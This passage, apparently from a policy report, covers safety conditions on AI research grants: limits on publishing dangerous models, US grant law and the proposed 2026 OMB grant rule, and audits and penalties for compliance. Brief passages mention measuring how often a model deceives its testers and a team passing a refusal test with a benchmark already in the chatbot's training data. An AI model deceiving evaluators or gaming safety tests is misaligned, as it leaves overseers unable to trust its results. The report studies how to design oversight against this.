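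The best limit will usually cover the weights or the detailed recipe and let the team publish the finding. In the water-plant example, the team could report that its model had found serious flaws, describe how it tested the model, and say which safeguards failed, without naming the plants or releasing the model. Other researchers would know the danger was real and could ask for access to check it. Some test questions are themselves instructions for an attack, though, and the team would have to keep those private too.

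As with exceptions to a sharing mandate, the person who decides on a limit should have no stake in the result, which rules out both the research team and the agency that funded it. That person should have to write down the specific misuse the limit prevents. The limit should expire, perhaps after a year, unless the funder justifies it again. By then a freely available model may be able to find the same flaws, in which case keeping the team's version secret would mainly hold back the people trying to fix them.

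## Legal limits on what a funder may demand

The law limits the terms a federal agency can attach to a grant, even if a university is willing to accept them. American courts generally ask whether the agency had authority to impose the term, whether recipients had clear notice of it, and whether it controls what they say outside the funded project. These limits mostly don't apply to private foundations, because the US Constitution restricts the government rather than private donors.

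### Authority, notice and speech

Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can impose a grant condition only if a law allows it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a programme's statute ranks above federal regulations, which rank above agency guidance and award terms. Some statutes let an agency head impose any condition that seems warranted, while others define the possible conditions narrowly. *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), the proposed government-wide grant rule written mostly by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, acknowledges this difference.

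In *King County v. Turner*, local governments challenged the Trump administration's authority to add new conditions to homelessness and transport grants it had already awarded. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements*, the decision raises questions about whether agencies may demand certain certifications from recipients.

In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the leading case on notice, the Supreme Court held that Congress must state a funding condition unambiguously, so that states can knowingly decide whether to take the money. OMB accepts that the principle generally applies to conditions agencies write themselves. A term requiring researchers to "develop AI responsibly" would probably fail, since nobody could tell from it which experiments to run or avoid.

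The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because the drinking age affects road safety. A rule about chatbots in university admissions would be hard to justify as a condition of a grant for training nurses.

The law on speech begins with *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. Clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme paid for with other money. The Court reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding its alternative, but it added that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overly broad funding conditions are harder to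 justify.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limited the government's power to control a grantee's speech outside the funded work. Congress had required organisations that took money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to American groups. An organisation that professes a belief during its funded work can't stay neutral the rest of the time, so the condition controlled its speech outside that work as well.

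The closest precedent for AI publication limits is *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), decided by a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. NIH offered Stanford a contract to study an artificial heart device, but wanted the right to block publication of preliminary results. Officials could object if the results might endanger public health by leading people to wrong conclusions, or might harm the agency. Stanford refused the clause, lost the contract and sued.

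Judge Harold Greene ruled the clause unconstitutional. He found its standards too vague, and he distinguished *Rust* because the clinic staff in that case could speak freely outside the funded project, whereas Stanford's scientists could not discuss their results anywhere without permission. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But an agency normally has more control under a contract than under a grant, so the clause would probably have been even harder to defend in a grant.

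### Three terms for an AI grant

A required safety report is fairly easy to defend because it concerns the funded project, and NSF can cite the 2022 law that directed it to collect information in proposals about risks to society. An agency could, for example, ask how often a model deceived its testers. Requiring the university to adopt a policy that advanced AI threatens humanity would be much harder to defend, because it would resemble the pledge about prostitution.

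A requirement for approval before publication is the most vulnerable of the three terms to legal challenge. Even with a named hazard, a deadline and an outside reviewer, the agency would be claiming a veto over what scientists say. The federal directive on fundamental research is another obstacle. A limit on releasing a model's weights may be easier to defend than a limit on a paper. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is a form of speech, but the law is much less settled on weights, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read.

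An AI agency that wanted its rules to cover a laboratory's unfunded work, as NIH's draft biosafety policy does, would first need a statute that supported it. The rules should also govern conduct rather than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funding from universities that denied military recruiters the same access as other employers, even though the condition applied far beyond any funded project. The Court treated access for recruiters as conduct. A rule on where a laboratory stores dangerous models is therefore more likely to be upheld than a rule on what its members may publish about them.

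The table suggests safer wording for each term. The annexes would list the exact tests and data.

| First draft | Main weakness | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The recipient will report on the safety of its AI." | Unclear what to test | "The recipient will run the tests in Annex A and report the results before the final payment." |
| "The recipient will obtain approval before publishing." | Gives officials a veto over speech | "The recipient will send the agency any paper describing a working attack 30 days before publication. The agency may comment but may not forbid publication." |
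| "The laboratory will apply these terms to all its research." | Authority, and speech outside the project | "The laboratory will keep any model trained on the data in Annex B on a secured server, whoever funds the work." |

The last version still depends on Congress having given the agency enough authority. None of the three protects a grant from cancellation.

### The misinformation grants

Since 2020, the government-wide guidance has let agencies end a grant, where the law permits, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration has used such clauses to end billions of dollars in awards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

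In April 2025, NSF began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation and disinformation. It argued that efforts to combat misinformation could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. Researchers who had met every condition of their awards still lost their funding. NSF ended well over 1,000 grants that spring, many on other subjects, such as diversity in science education.

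*Rust* gives an agency considerable freedom to choose which subjects it funds, but ending grants to punish a viewpoint is harder to justify. In June 2025, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found that the researchers would probably succeed in showing that some terminations targeted a viewpoint and that others were made by form letters without adequate reasons. In August, an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

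NSF did better in other courts. In August 2025, a judge in New York denied a request by 16 states to restore NSF grants, and in September a judge in Washington denied a similar one from scientific and academic groups. All of these were preliminary rulings on what should happen while the cases continued.

The judges disagreed partly about which court should hear such cases. On 21 August 2025, in a dispute over NIH grants, the Supreme Court voted five to four that challenges to the termination of individual grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to resume a grant. A university compensated two years later may already have lost the students and engineers who worked on the project.

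President Trump went further on 7 August 2025 with an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It required senior political appointees to review discretionary awards, for which agencies choose the recipients, and directed OMB to make such awards easier to end. According to OMB, the White House's examples of wasteful grants included gain-of-function research and "AI-powered social media censorship tools". Funders had tried to improve safety in the first field through grant conditions, and many researchers would call the second AI safety.

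### The grant rule of May 2026

OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed the new grant rule on 29 May 2026. The rule would require senior appointees to check that the proposals an agency had selected were consistent with the law, its priorities and the national interest. Peer review would remain advisory. Where applicable, discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

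The government's main reason for the rule is accountability. OMB argues that agencies under President Biden diverted public money to ideological projects, and cites a Senate committee report that classified 27% of NSF's new grants in 2024 as ideological, up from 0.29% in 2021. Officials also say the rule would prevent waste, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that a second review would make scientific peer review less objective, as the University of Washington's *Sen. Collins Asks OMB to Withdraw Parts of Grant Rule* reports. The American Council on Education's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* describes a letter in which higher education groups made a similar complaint.

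Elected leaders can reasonably decide that the country needs more research on AI security and less on advertising. It is less clear why an appointee should then reconsider each proposal that scientists have judged best on that subject. Publishing the priorities in the call for proposals would give leaders most of the control they want and let applicants know the rules before they write.

#### Ending or suspending a grant

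The rule would let an agency end a discretionary award whenever it decided this was in its interest. The agency would have to give a brief reason, but it would not have to offer a hearing unless another law required one. Recipients could submit a short statement about their costs, and the government would generally reimburse allowable costs incurred before the termination.

OMB compares this to the government's long-standing power to end procurement contracts for its own convenience. It argues that priorities and facts change, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to keep paying for a project that no longer serves the programme. It considered relying on stricter screening before awards and closer monitoring afterwards, but concluded that agencies would still need a way to stop a project partway through.

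Collins objected to the lack of an appeal. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats argued that the proposal's "undefined and shifting grant conditions" fail the Supreme Court's requirements that conditions be clear and related to the programme. OMB had already argued that anyone who accepts the termination clause knows the risk. That may satisfy the courts that grantees had notice, but it doesn't help a researcher plan a three-year experiment.

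The comparison with contracts is also incomplete. A contractor can claim reasonable expenses for winding up the work, while the proposed rule lets the agency decide whether to cover many of the costs that follow a grant's termination. A university that has promised a doctoral student three years of support may have to find the rest of the money itself.

Agencies would also gain the power to suspend work temporarily, and they could add conditions during a grant based on listed risk factors. They would still need the recipient's agreement to add other conditions, including a new safety test that they couldn't tie to one of those factors. The rule would also recognise programme-wide conditions where an agency found elevated risks across a programme. The rule was written largely with financial and administrative problems in mind, so an agency that wanted to use it for dangerous AI should say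 so in its award terms.

#### Papers, conferences and foreign partners

The rule would bar grants from paying publication costs unless a statute required them or the agency approved them in advance, case by case. OMB argues that publishing is often unnecessary to a grant's main purpose and may serve a researcher's reputation more than the programme. This is a strange view, since a result nobody can read is of little use to the public. AIBS, an association of biological science organisations, says the rule would restrict how research reaches the public.

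AI researchers can often post a paper online for free, so the limit on fees would affect them less than biologists. A related limit could affect them more, since grants could pay for conference attendance only if the agency had approved the conference and listed it in the award terms. A team that finished an unexpected safety study in its second year might have no money to present it. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an advocacy page, notes that scientists also use conferences to get feedback and find collaborators.

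An agency could use these rules to favour convenient results by paying the costs of presenting a successful safety test but not a failed one. This would be milder than the veto in *Stanford*, because the researchers could still post the paper themselves. To prevent such selective funding, the agency could approve a fixed publication and travel budget when it made the award, before anyone knew the results.

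The rule would also bar grant recipients from spending grant money on collaborations with certain foreign countries and organisations, including on travel and overhead. Agencies could make exceptions when a collaboration posed no national security risk and served the national interest. OMB wants one standard for all agencies, modelled on a law that has long restricted NASA's dealings with China. Researchers could still use other money to work with these partners.

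Espionage and the theft of research are real concerns, but a broad ban would also restrict useful safety work. If the final rule covers China, an American laboratory could need special permission to use its grant to work with a Chinese university on comparing tests for dangerous AI. The exception would allow this in principle, but an official has little to gain by approving it and could be blamed if something went wrong.

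### Where the rule stands

The proposal drew 496,769 public comments, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that opponents were threatening to sue. Congress then passed a temporary funding law that bars OMB from issuing the proposed rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

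The block was still in force in early December, while Congress negotiated the next funding bill. Collins and some House Democrats supported an extension, but Congress had not passed one. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it finishes its review. The rule generally couldn't take effect until at least 30 days after publication, so the earliest date is about mid-January 2027.

The block leaves the existing termination clauses in place. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that several agencies have begun to put parts of the proposal, including political review and limits on foreign collaboration, into their own policies, calls and award terms. Researchers should therefore read the terms of each new award, whatever Congress does.

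### Foundations

A foundation can require approval before publication without raising a First Amendment problem, because its power comes from a contract. Once a university signs, the foundation can sue to enforce the agreement, or stop paying where its terms allow. Like an agency, it generally needs the university's consent to add a duty later. A researcher who thinks a foundation cancelled a grant for political reasons usually has to point to a breach of the agreement, because it is not in itself unlawful for a foundation to favor a viewpoint.

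Charity law also limits US foundations, which must spend their money on charitable purposes. To qualify, research normally has to serve the public interest rather than a private company's, and publishing the results is the usual way to show that it does. Delaying publication to protect people from a dangerous model should be easy to justify, but a donor who used a foundation to buy secret research for his own AI company would violate these rules.

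When a private foundation funds an organisation that isn't a public charity, such as a small AI safety company, tax rules also require it to investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement and collect reports on how the money is used. This already covers much of the paperwork that a safety term would need, and the foundation could ask for test results in the same reports.

### Britain and the European Union

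British public funders also work through grant agreements, but they must act within their legal powers and respect the right to free expression under the Human Rights Act. Courts can review their decisions. English universities have separate duties to protect academics' freedom to question accepted ideas and express unpopular opinions. These duties do not bind the funder, but they give a university good reason to refuse a term that would make it silence its staff.

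In February 2016, the British government announced a clause that would stop grant recipients from using the money to influence Parliament, government or political parties. Academics objected that it could prevent them from giving advice based on publicly funded research. The government paused the clause that April and later replaced it with general grant standards.

OMB's proposed rule would apply the same idea more narrowly, forbidding grant-funded messages on policy positions unrelated to the award's objectives. An AI researcher who told a legislative committee about a flaw found under the grant would probably be safe, but one who also recommended a new law might not know whether the rule allowed it.

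British protections don't guarantee continued funding, since DSIT can end an Alignment Project grant by giving notice. A British safety team may therefore have a good claim if its funder tries to censor it, but a weak one if the funder decides to spend the money elsewhere.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that academic freedom be respected, and it binds the European Commission when it awards research money. The standard Horizon Europe agreement lists the grounds for termination and normally requires both sides to agree to changes. These terms give recipients more stability than DSIT's agreement does, but they would make it harder for the Commission to add a safety test after work had started.

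### When officials turn the power against safety research

A safety funder might welcome some of the powers in OMB's proposal. For example, if a model did alarmingly well on a hacking test, an agency could suspend training without ending the grant. But the proposed standard is the agency's own interest, so an official could also use this power to stop a team that was about to show that a model the government had bought was unsafe.

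The misinformation grants show how quickly a safety topic can lose political support. One administration may see a tool for spotting AI-generated political videos as protection for voters, and the next as censorship. OMB also complains that agencies under Biden burdened recipients with conditions largely unrelated to a programme's purpose. A safety test imposed on every computer science grant would invite the same complaint. A hacking test for teams that build hacking tools would be much easier to defend and would probably find more problems per dollar.

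Federal safety terms should leave officials little discretion. A clause requiring "any further safety measures the agency requests" would give the next programme officer nearly unlimited control over the project, even if the current one is cautious. A named test with a fixed threshold and a deadline is harder to misuse. But a fixed threshold will sometimes stop a harmless project, so a foundation with a small and trusted staff may prefer more flexible wording.

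Easy termination could also make researchers less willing to report bad results. A team that reaches a stop-and-report trigger has to give the agency news that might lead it to end the grant. Under the proposed rule, the agency would generally have to keep the right to end the award, so it couldn't promise continued funding. It could agree beforehand to consider paying to secure the model and finish the safety analysis after a termination, since the rule would let it allow some later costs.

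A foundation could make a firmer promise, such as setting aside $50,000 for a federally funded team to complete and publish a safety study if the agency withdrew its funding. The foundation would pay only if that happened, so a modest reserve could protect several projects. The reserve would still need to be large enough to pay for more than one of them, because an administration that changes its priorities tends to end many grants in the same week.

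## Checking compliance and enforcing the terms

Nobody appears to have audited safety terms in AI grants, but audits of rules on papers, data and clinical trials have found compliance rates from about 90% to below 10%. Researchers mostly comply when the funder can easily see a breach and withholds money until they fix it.

### Five audits

In the largest audit, carried out in 2018, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto checked whether papers from research supported by 12 North American and European funders were free to read, as the funders required. Winter reports in *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* that the share of papers that were free ranged from about 90% at NIH and the Wellcome Trust to 23% at Canada's social science funder.

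Two audits examined whether clinical trials had reported their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, as many must within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, covered every trial they could identify whose results were due under US law. The HHS Office of Inspector General, in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), covered only NIH-funded trials.

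The last two audits concern data sharing. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* (Couture, Blake and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to collect data from research on the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The council that funded the research with Exxon's damages payments had required grantees to make their data public within a year of collecting them. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from researchers who had promised in their papers to share it.

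| Audit | Sample | What counted as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and Sugimoto | About 1.3 million papers | Free to read from a journal or repository | About two-thirds |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 trials due by September 2019 | Results submitted within a year | 41% on time, 64% at any time |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | 72 trials due in 2019 or 2020 | Results submitted by the deadline | 49% on time, 65% at any time |
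| Couture and colleagues | 315 projects funded from 1989 to 2010 | The team received any data at all | 26% |
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 papers from January 2019 | The authors sent the data | 6.8% |

The figures differ partly because the teams measured different things. The oil-spill figure is generous because one dataset was enough for a project to count. The researchers who promised data were meeting a journal's requirement, not a funder's. The law on trials binds the trial's sponsor, who may not be its funder. Some of the papers that Larivière and Sugimoto found locked may have become free later, after a delay the funder allowed.

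Still, a funder of AI research should not assume that most grantees will comply. In the earlier invented example, the condition changed about 11 of the 30 funded projects at 80% compliance. It would have changed about 12 at 90% compliance, and three or four at the oil-spill council's rate.

### Two NIH rules with different results

NIH is the most useful case because it got about 90% compliance with its rule on depositing manuscripts and about half that with its rule on reporting trial results. Some of the difference comes from the work involved, since depositing a finished manuscript is quick, while trial results have to be put into a special format. Researchers told the inspector general's auditors that the reporting system was hard to use and could overwrite what they had already entered.

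NIH also enforced the two rules differently. It delays grant money when papers are missing. For trials covered by the reporting law, the funding agency must verify that a recipient has submitted its results before releasing any remaining or future grant money, and must give the recipient 30 days' notice to correct a breach. But NIH kept paying, and 21 of the 37 teams that reported late or not at all began a new NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. An official told the auditors that NIH did not restrict funding because doing so would halt money to the whole institution.

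NIH's own scientists ran half of the 72 trials and outside institutions ran the other half, which allows a rough comparison of two ways of enforcing the reporting deadline. The office in charge of NIH's own scientists started reminding them about six months before the deadline. It sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it, and 11 of the 16 eventually reported. Outside teams got no advance reminder, and 21 of them missed the deadline. NIH's central grants policy office sent a notice to only one of these teams, which reported 299 days late. None of the other 20 reported during the period the auditors examined.

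NIH employs the first group and has more power over them, so the letters can't account for all of the difference. But a letter costs so little that a funder should send one even if it works only occasionally. Being audited may also help. By February 2022, while the auditors were still working, 14 of the 25 missing results had come in.

In March 2023, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. NIH has since sent grantee organisations more than 300 letters about possible breaches, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025). These steps show effort, but finding out how many more trials now report on time would require repeating the 2022 audit.

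### Early evidence on NIH's data policy

*How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* (2026) used a five-tier scale to score how well papers published from 2011 to 2025 shared their data. It found no clear improvement after any major funder introduced a strong mandate. The average score of NIH-funded papers was about 0.25 points lower after the 2023 policy than before it. For comparison, papers funded by the European Research Council averaged 5.3 points, and about 63% counted as compliant. Scores rose measurably, by around 0.01 points, at only two funders, the Wellcome Trust and Britain's biology research council.

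This is weak evidence against NIH's policy, because the policy covers grants that researchers applied for from January 2023, and many papers published by 2025 came from older grants under the 2003 rules. It is better evidence about the other funders, some of whose mandates date from 2017 or 2018.

GAO found that when the policy took effect, NIH had also not finished the guidance its staff needed to judge whether researchers were complying with their data plans. The new yes-or-no form should make checking easier, and NIH is moving existing awards onto it through their annual progress reports. If those reports also give each dataset's permanent identifier, a simple program can check whether the dataset exists.

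The policy on papers has had a quicker effect. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) reports that removing the 12-month embargo sped up public access, though substantial delays remain.

### Why researchers follow some rules

*Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (Wareham, 2018) reports that Larivière and Sugimoto found higher compliance in medicine than in chemistry, engineering or the social sciences. But they thought the funder mattered more than the culture of the field. NIH and the Wellcome Trust require researchers' final reports to link to the free version of each paper. This makes the rule hard to forget, and the funder can check each link in seconds.

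Compliance is also easier when grantees have one obvious place to deposit their papers or data. NIH has PubMed Central for papers, while the oil-spill council never told grantees where to archive their data. But a repository alone is not enough. Canada's health research agency supported its own version of PubMed Central, yet researchers deposited only 4% of the studies the agency funded, and the site closed in 2018.

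A deadline works best if it falls while the researcher is still thinking about the project. Larivière and Sugimoto found higher compliance where funders required papers to be deposited at publication rather than later. In the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, submissions rose sharply as the due date approached. Data are harder to recover when a funder waits. The oil-spill team's one full-time and three part-time staff spent two years looking for data, some of it more than 20 years old. For half of the 234 projects that yielded nothing, researchers replied at first and then stopped, and the team couldn't reach anyone for another 35%. Researchers refused outright on only four projects. Most of these grantees might have handed over the data if someone had asked before the last payment.

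The council's written rule seems to have achieved little. Its funding documents did not mention public data until 1994, and data recovery was slightly worse for projects after that than for the whole group. Couture and colleagues suspect that earlier projects did better because scientists felt more like a community just after the spill, and because an early effort to collect data had encouraged them to organise it. When projects under the written rule did send data, it was better documented.

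Experience also helps sponsors report on time. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of doing so compared with the smallest sponsors, after adjusting for other differences. Large sponsors probably have staff who report results regularly. A small AI lab has no such staff, so a funder should give it a template and a contact person.

The best evidence on withholding money comes from NIH and Wellcome, which both announced in 2012 that they would start doing so when researchers broke their open-access rules. Wellcome then withheld 63 payments in about a year because papers were not open, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014). Its compliance rate rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% two years later. NIH began delaying funding in July 2013, and its rate rose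 from 75% to 82%. The share of papers in breach therefore fell by nearly a third at Wellcome and by more than a quarter at NIH.

Neither funder had a comparison group, and open access was spreading anyway, with compliance at Britain's research councils rising by 20% or more between 2009 and 2016. The timing is still encouraging, and the penalty was mild, since a researcher could end it by depositing a paper. NSF uses a similar method for Arctic research, checking that grantees have archived their data in its Arctic Data Center or an acceptable substitute before it gives them more money.

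An AI funder could require each team to file its safety-test record in a specified archive and link to it in the final report. The funder would release the last payment once software had found the record. The software could also confirm that the record names the model version, the tasks and the number of attempts, but it couldn't assess the quality of the test.

### Paper compliance

Paper compliance means producing the required document without changing the research. The most common example is a sentence copied from a journal's template. Among the papers Gabelica and colleagues collected, the most frequent statement was that the data were available on reasonable request. Authors who made this promise were no more likely to supply data than authors who made none. Researchers funded by Canada's health agency still use this wording. In *Data-sharing practices in publications funded by the Canadian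 Institutes of Health Research*, 69% of 361 papers had a data statement, but 13% offered the data "upon request" and 14% on "reasonable request".

Statements that a paper's data are public are not always true. In *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, Vorland, Chung and colleagues (2026) checked 400 papers on ageing from 2017 to 2022, all supported by a group of NIH-funded centres. Half had no statement about data, and 92% had none about code. Of the 195 papers with a statement that their data were public, the auditors could find individual measurements for 63%.

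How often the auditors found data depended on where authors said it was. They found it 90% of the time when authors named a repository and 40% of the time when authors pointed to a supplementary file. When authors wrote that the data were in the paper itself, the auditors never found them. One paper referred readers to a website for its code, but the web address had expired and now led to an advertisement. Even the 90% is optimistic, because the auditors looked only for some raw data and didn't check that the files were complete.

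An archive can also contain files that nobody can use. The oil-spill team received data from 81 projects, but the data from 21 of them came with too little explanation to publish. An AI team could upload a model's weights without the code to load them, and a check that only confirms a file exists would accept the upload.

AI researchers have already tried written risk statements on a large scale, in the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Reviewers were meant to check that each statement was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper because of the statement alone. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply. Several referees complained on social media about the statements' quality, according to Prunkl and colleagues, who warn that authors may be vague or biased and that a shallow statement can give readers a false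 sense of security.

A few referees' complaints don't show how many statements were poor, but the strongest consequences came when ethics advisers examined papers that reviewers had flagged. A funder with limited staff would probably do better to read ten project reports closely than to collect a paragraph on ethics from everyone. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. UK Research and Innovation has also dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

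A team can meet a safety-testing condition on paper by choosing a test it knows it will pass. Suppose a grant requires a university to test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The team uses a published list of 200 questions in English, most of which appeared in the chatbot's training data, and reports a 99% refusal rate. The report is accurate, but the chatbot might still answer the same questions in Welsh. To prevent this, the funder should choose the test or have an outside tester add questions the team hasn't seen. It could also ask for the weakest result alongside the average.

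### How many grants to audit

A funder can check every grant for a missing record, but usually only a few for a bad test. Suppose it has 60 grants that require an outside safety test, and 12 of the recipients have skipped it. The funder audits 10 grants at random. The chance that it happens to pick only from the 48 honest ones is:

*(48 × 47 × … × 39) ÷ (60 × 59 × … × 51) ≈ 0.09*

The funder has about a 91% chance of finding at least one breach, which is enough if it only wants to know whether breaches are occurring. But each of the 12 offenders has a one in six chance of being audited, so on average the funder will catch two of them.

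If the test costs £20,000, a recipient who thinks only about money will skip it unless:

*chance of being caught × penalty > cost of complying*

If a breach has a one in six chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed £120,000 to deter it, which is more than some AI safety grants are worth. The table shows how the figure changes if the funder audits differently.

| Audit plan | Chance of catching each offender | Penalty must exceed |
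|---|---|---|
| 10 random audits that miss half of all breaches | 8% | £240,000 |
| 10 random audits | 17% | £120,000 |
| 10 random audits a year for three years | 42% | About £47,500 |
| 30 random audits | 50% | £40,000 |
| A reliable automatic check of all 60 | 100% | £20,000 |

The three-year plan assumes that an auditor can still detect the breach later, as is possible when a test never took place. The last row shows why proof of testing is valuable. If every team has to submit a certificate from the outside tester, the funder could deter all 12 teams from a breach by holding back a final payment of £25,000.

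The penalty for skipping a required test can often be smaller than it would need to be if researchers cared only about money. Most don't, since some want to run the test anyway and others worry about their reputation with the funder. But the university may pay the penalty while the laboratory avoids the work. Withholding money from the project itself puts pressure on the people who can fix the problem.

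The funder can also choose which teams to audit based on risk. If 20 of the 60 teams train models on hazardous data, the funder might audit seven of those and three of the other 40. Each high-risk team would then face a 35% chance of an audit. Some audits should stay random, because otherwise a team that looks harmless would know it could skip the test undetected.

Checking compliance is affordable even for a large funder. NIH had nearly 65,000 outside awards in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Monitoring of External Research Can Be Improved* (2025). Spending an hour checking each award would take about 36 full-time staff, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. The same staff could instead check one award in 20 for 20 hours each. NIH spends tens of billions of dollars a year on this research, so it could pay for both kinds of check.

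### From a reminder to debarment

Funders have a wide range of penalties, and mostly use the mildest. The table runs roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Penalty | What the funder does | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Writes before the deadline | NIH's in-house office writes every other month as the deadline approaches |
| Formal notice | Names the breach and asks for a correction | More than 300 NIH letters on trial results |
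| Publicity | Lists overdue work by name | DeVito and colleagues run a public site that names each overdue trial |
| Withheld payment | Holds money until the recipient complies | 63 payments at Wellcome, according to Physics Today |
| No new grants | Refuses or delays the next award | NSF does this when project reports are missing |
| Repayment | Recovers money that the recipient misused | Agencies rarely do it, Bateyko and Levy note |
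| Suspension or termination | Stops the project, for a time or for good | NIH did both to EcoHealth's grant |
| Debarment | Bars the recipient from federal funding for years | Five years for EcoHealth and its president |

Severe penalties often hurt people who did nothing wrong. If NIH cut off funding to a medical school because one professor had not reported a trial, it would also stop the work of hundreds of colleagues, and some patients might lose a treatment. This problem is worst when the breach is discovered after the grant has ended. Trial results are due up to a year after the trial finishes, when there may be no payment left to delay, so the funder has to threaten the institution's other grants or do nothing. An AI funder can avoid this situation by making the safety report due before the final payment.

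Ending a grant can defeat the funder's purpose. A team that loses its funding is unlikely to finish the missing safety test, and it may take the project to a funder that asks fewer questions. Heavy penalties also need good evidence and a fair hearing, and EcoHealth's debarment took almost seven years.

Agencies also tend to look for fraud more than for poor performance, according to Bateyko and Levy. They do not always collect even routine reports on time. In autumn 2024, NIH had 959 awards with overdue final progress reports and 1,283 with overdue final financial reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *GAO urges NIH to up oversight on ‘delinquent’ reports, unused funds*. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants* found that NIH also did not consistently make sure that recipients fixed the problems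 found in their own financial audits.

A large fine does little good if nobody expects to pay it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, could fine trial sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to report results. DeVito and colleagues estimated it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no sign that it had fined anyone. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance. On-time reporting had stopped improving in 2018, and only 31% of trials sponsored by the US government reported on time, the lowest rate. The maximum fine has since risen to $14,724 a day, and the FDA now posts its notices of noncompliance online.

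In the example of 60 grants, suppose the funder imposes its penalty on only one in ten of the offenders it catches. An offender's chance of being penalised falls to one in 60, and the penalty needed to deter offenders on financial grounds alone rises to £1.2 million. Few AI grants are that large. A funder would do better to choose a penalty it is willing to use every time, such as a short delay in payment, and to write the steps for imposing it into the award terms so that a programme officer doesn't have to decide whether to start a dispute.

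The funder depends on researchers to report bad news, so the safety terms should also allow penalties only for failing to run a test or report its result, never for a worrying result. A team that admits within 30 days that it missed a test could get an extension and no penalty, while a team whose missed test is discovered in an audit would lose the final payment. Researchers who made an honest mistake would then have a good reason to report it before an audit.

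## Effects on open science and research output

Economists have generally found that more people built on research that funders helped to open up than on similar research that stayed closed. In American pathogen research, the number of papers per dollar fell sharply under strict security rules, though the rules probably don't explain the whole drop. These studies cover genes, mice, journal articles and pathogens, so they are better evidence of how openness works than of how much an AI funder would gain from it.

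### A two-year restriction on genes

Laboratories that broke the Bermuda rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant, but the rule covered only the public Human Genome Project. Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and published its own draft genome in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who made a commercial discovery with the data had to negotiate a licence. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, which happened by 2003 at the latest.

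Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had restricted with genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects traits or diseases, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

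The main weakness of this comparison is that the genes left to Celera may have been less interesting, because the public project deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. Williams therefore also compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Scientists' earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into, yet they still knew less about the second group years later. Taking all her tests together, Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

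This doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project originally aimed to finish in 2005, and many observers think competition from Celera sped it up.

### Cheaper mice and free papers

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. One produced onco mice, which are prone to cancer, and the other produced Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont limited academics' use of the mice and claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 NIH negotiated agreements in which DuPont gave academics a free licence and dropped those claims. The agreements also made the mice available from a non-profit repository.

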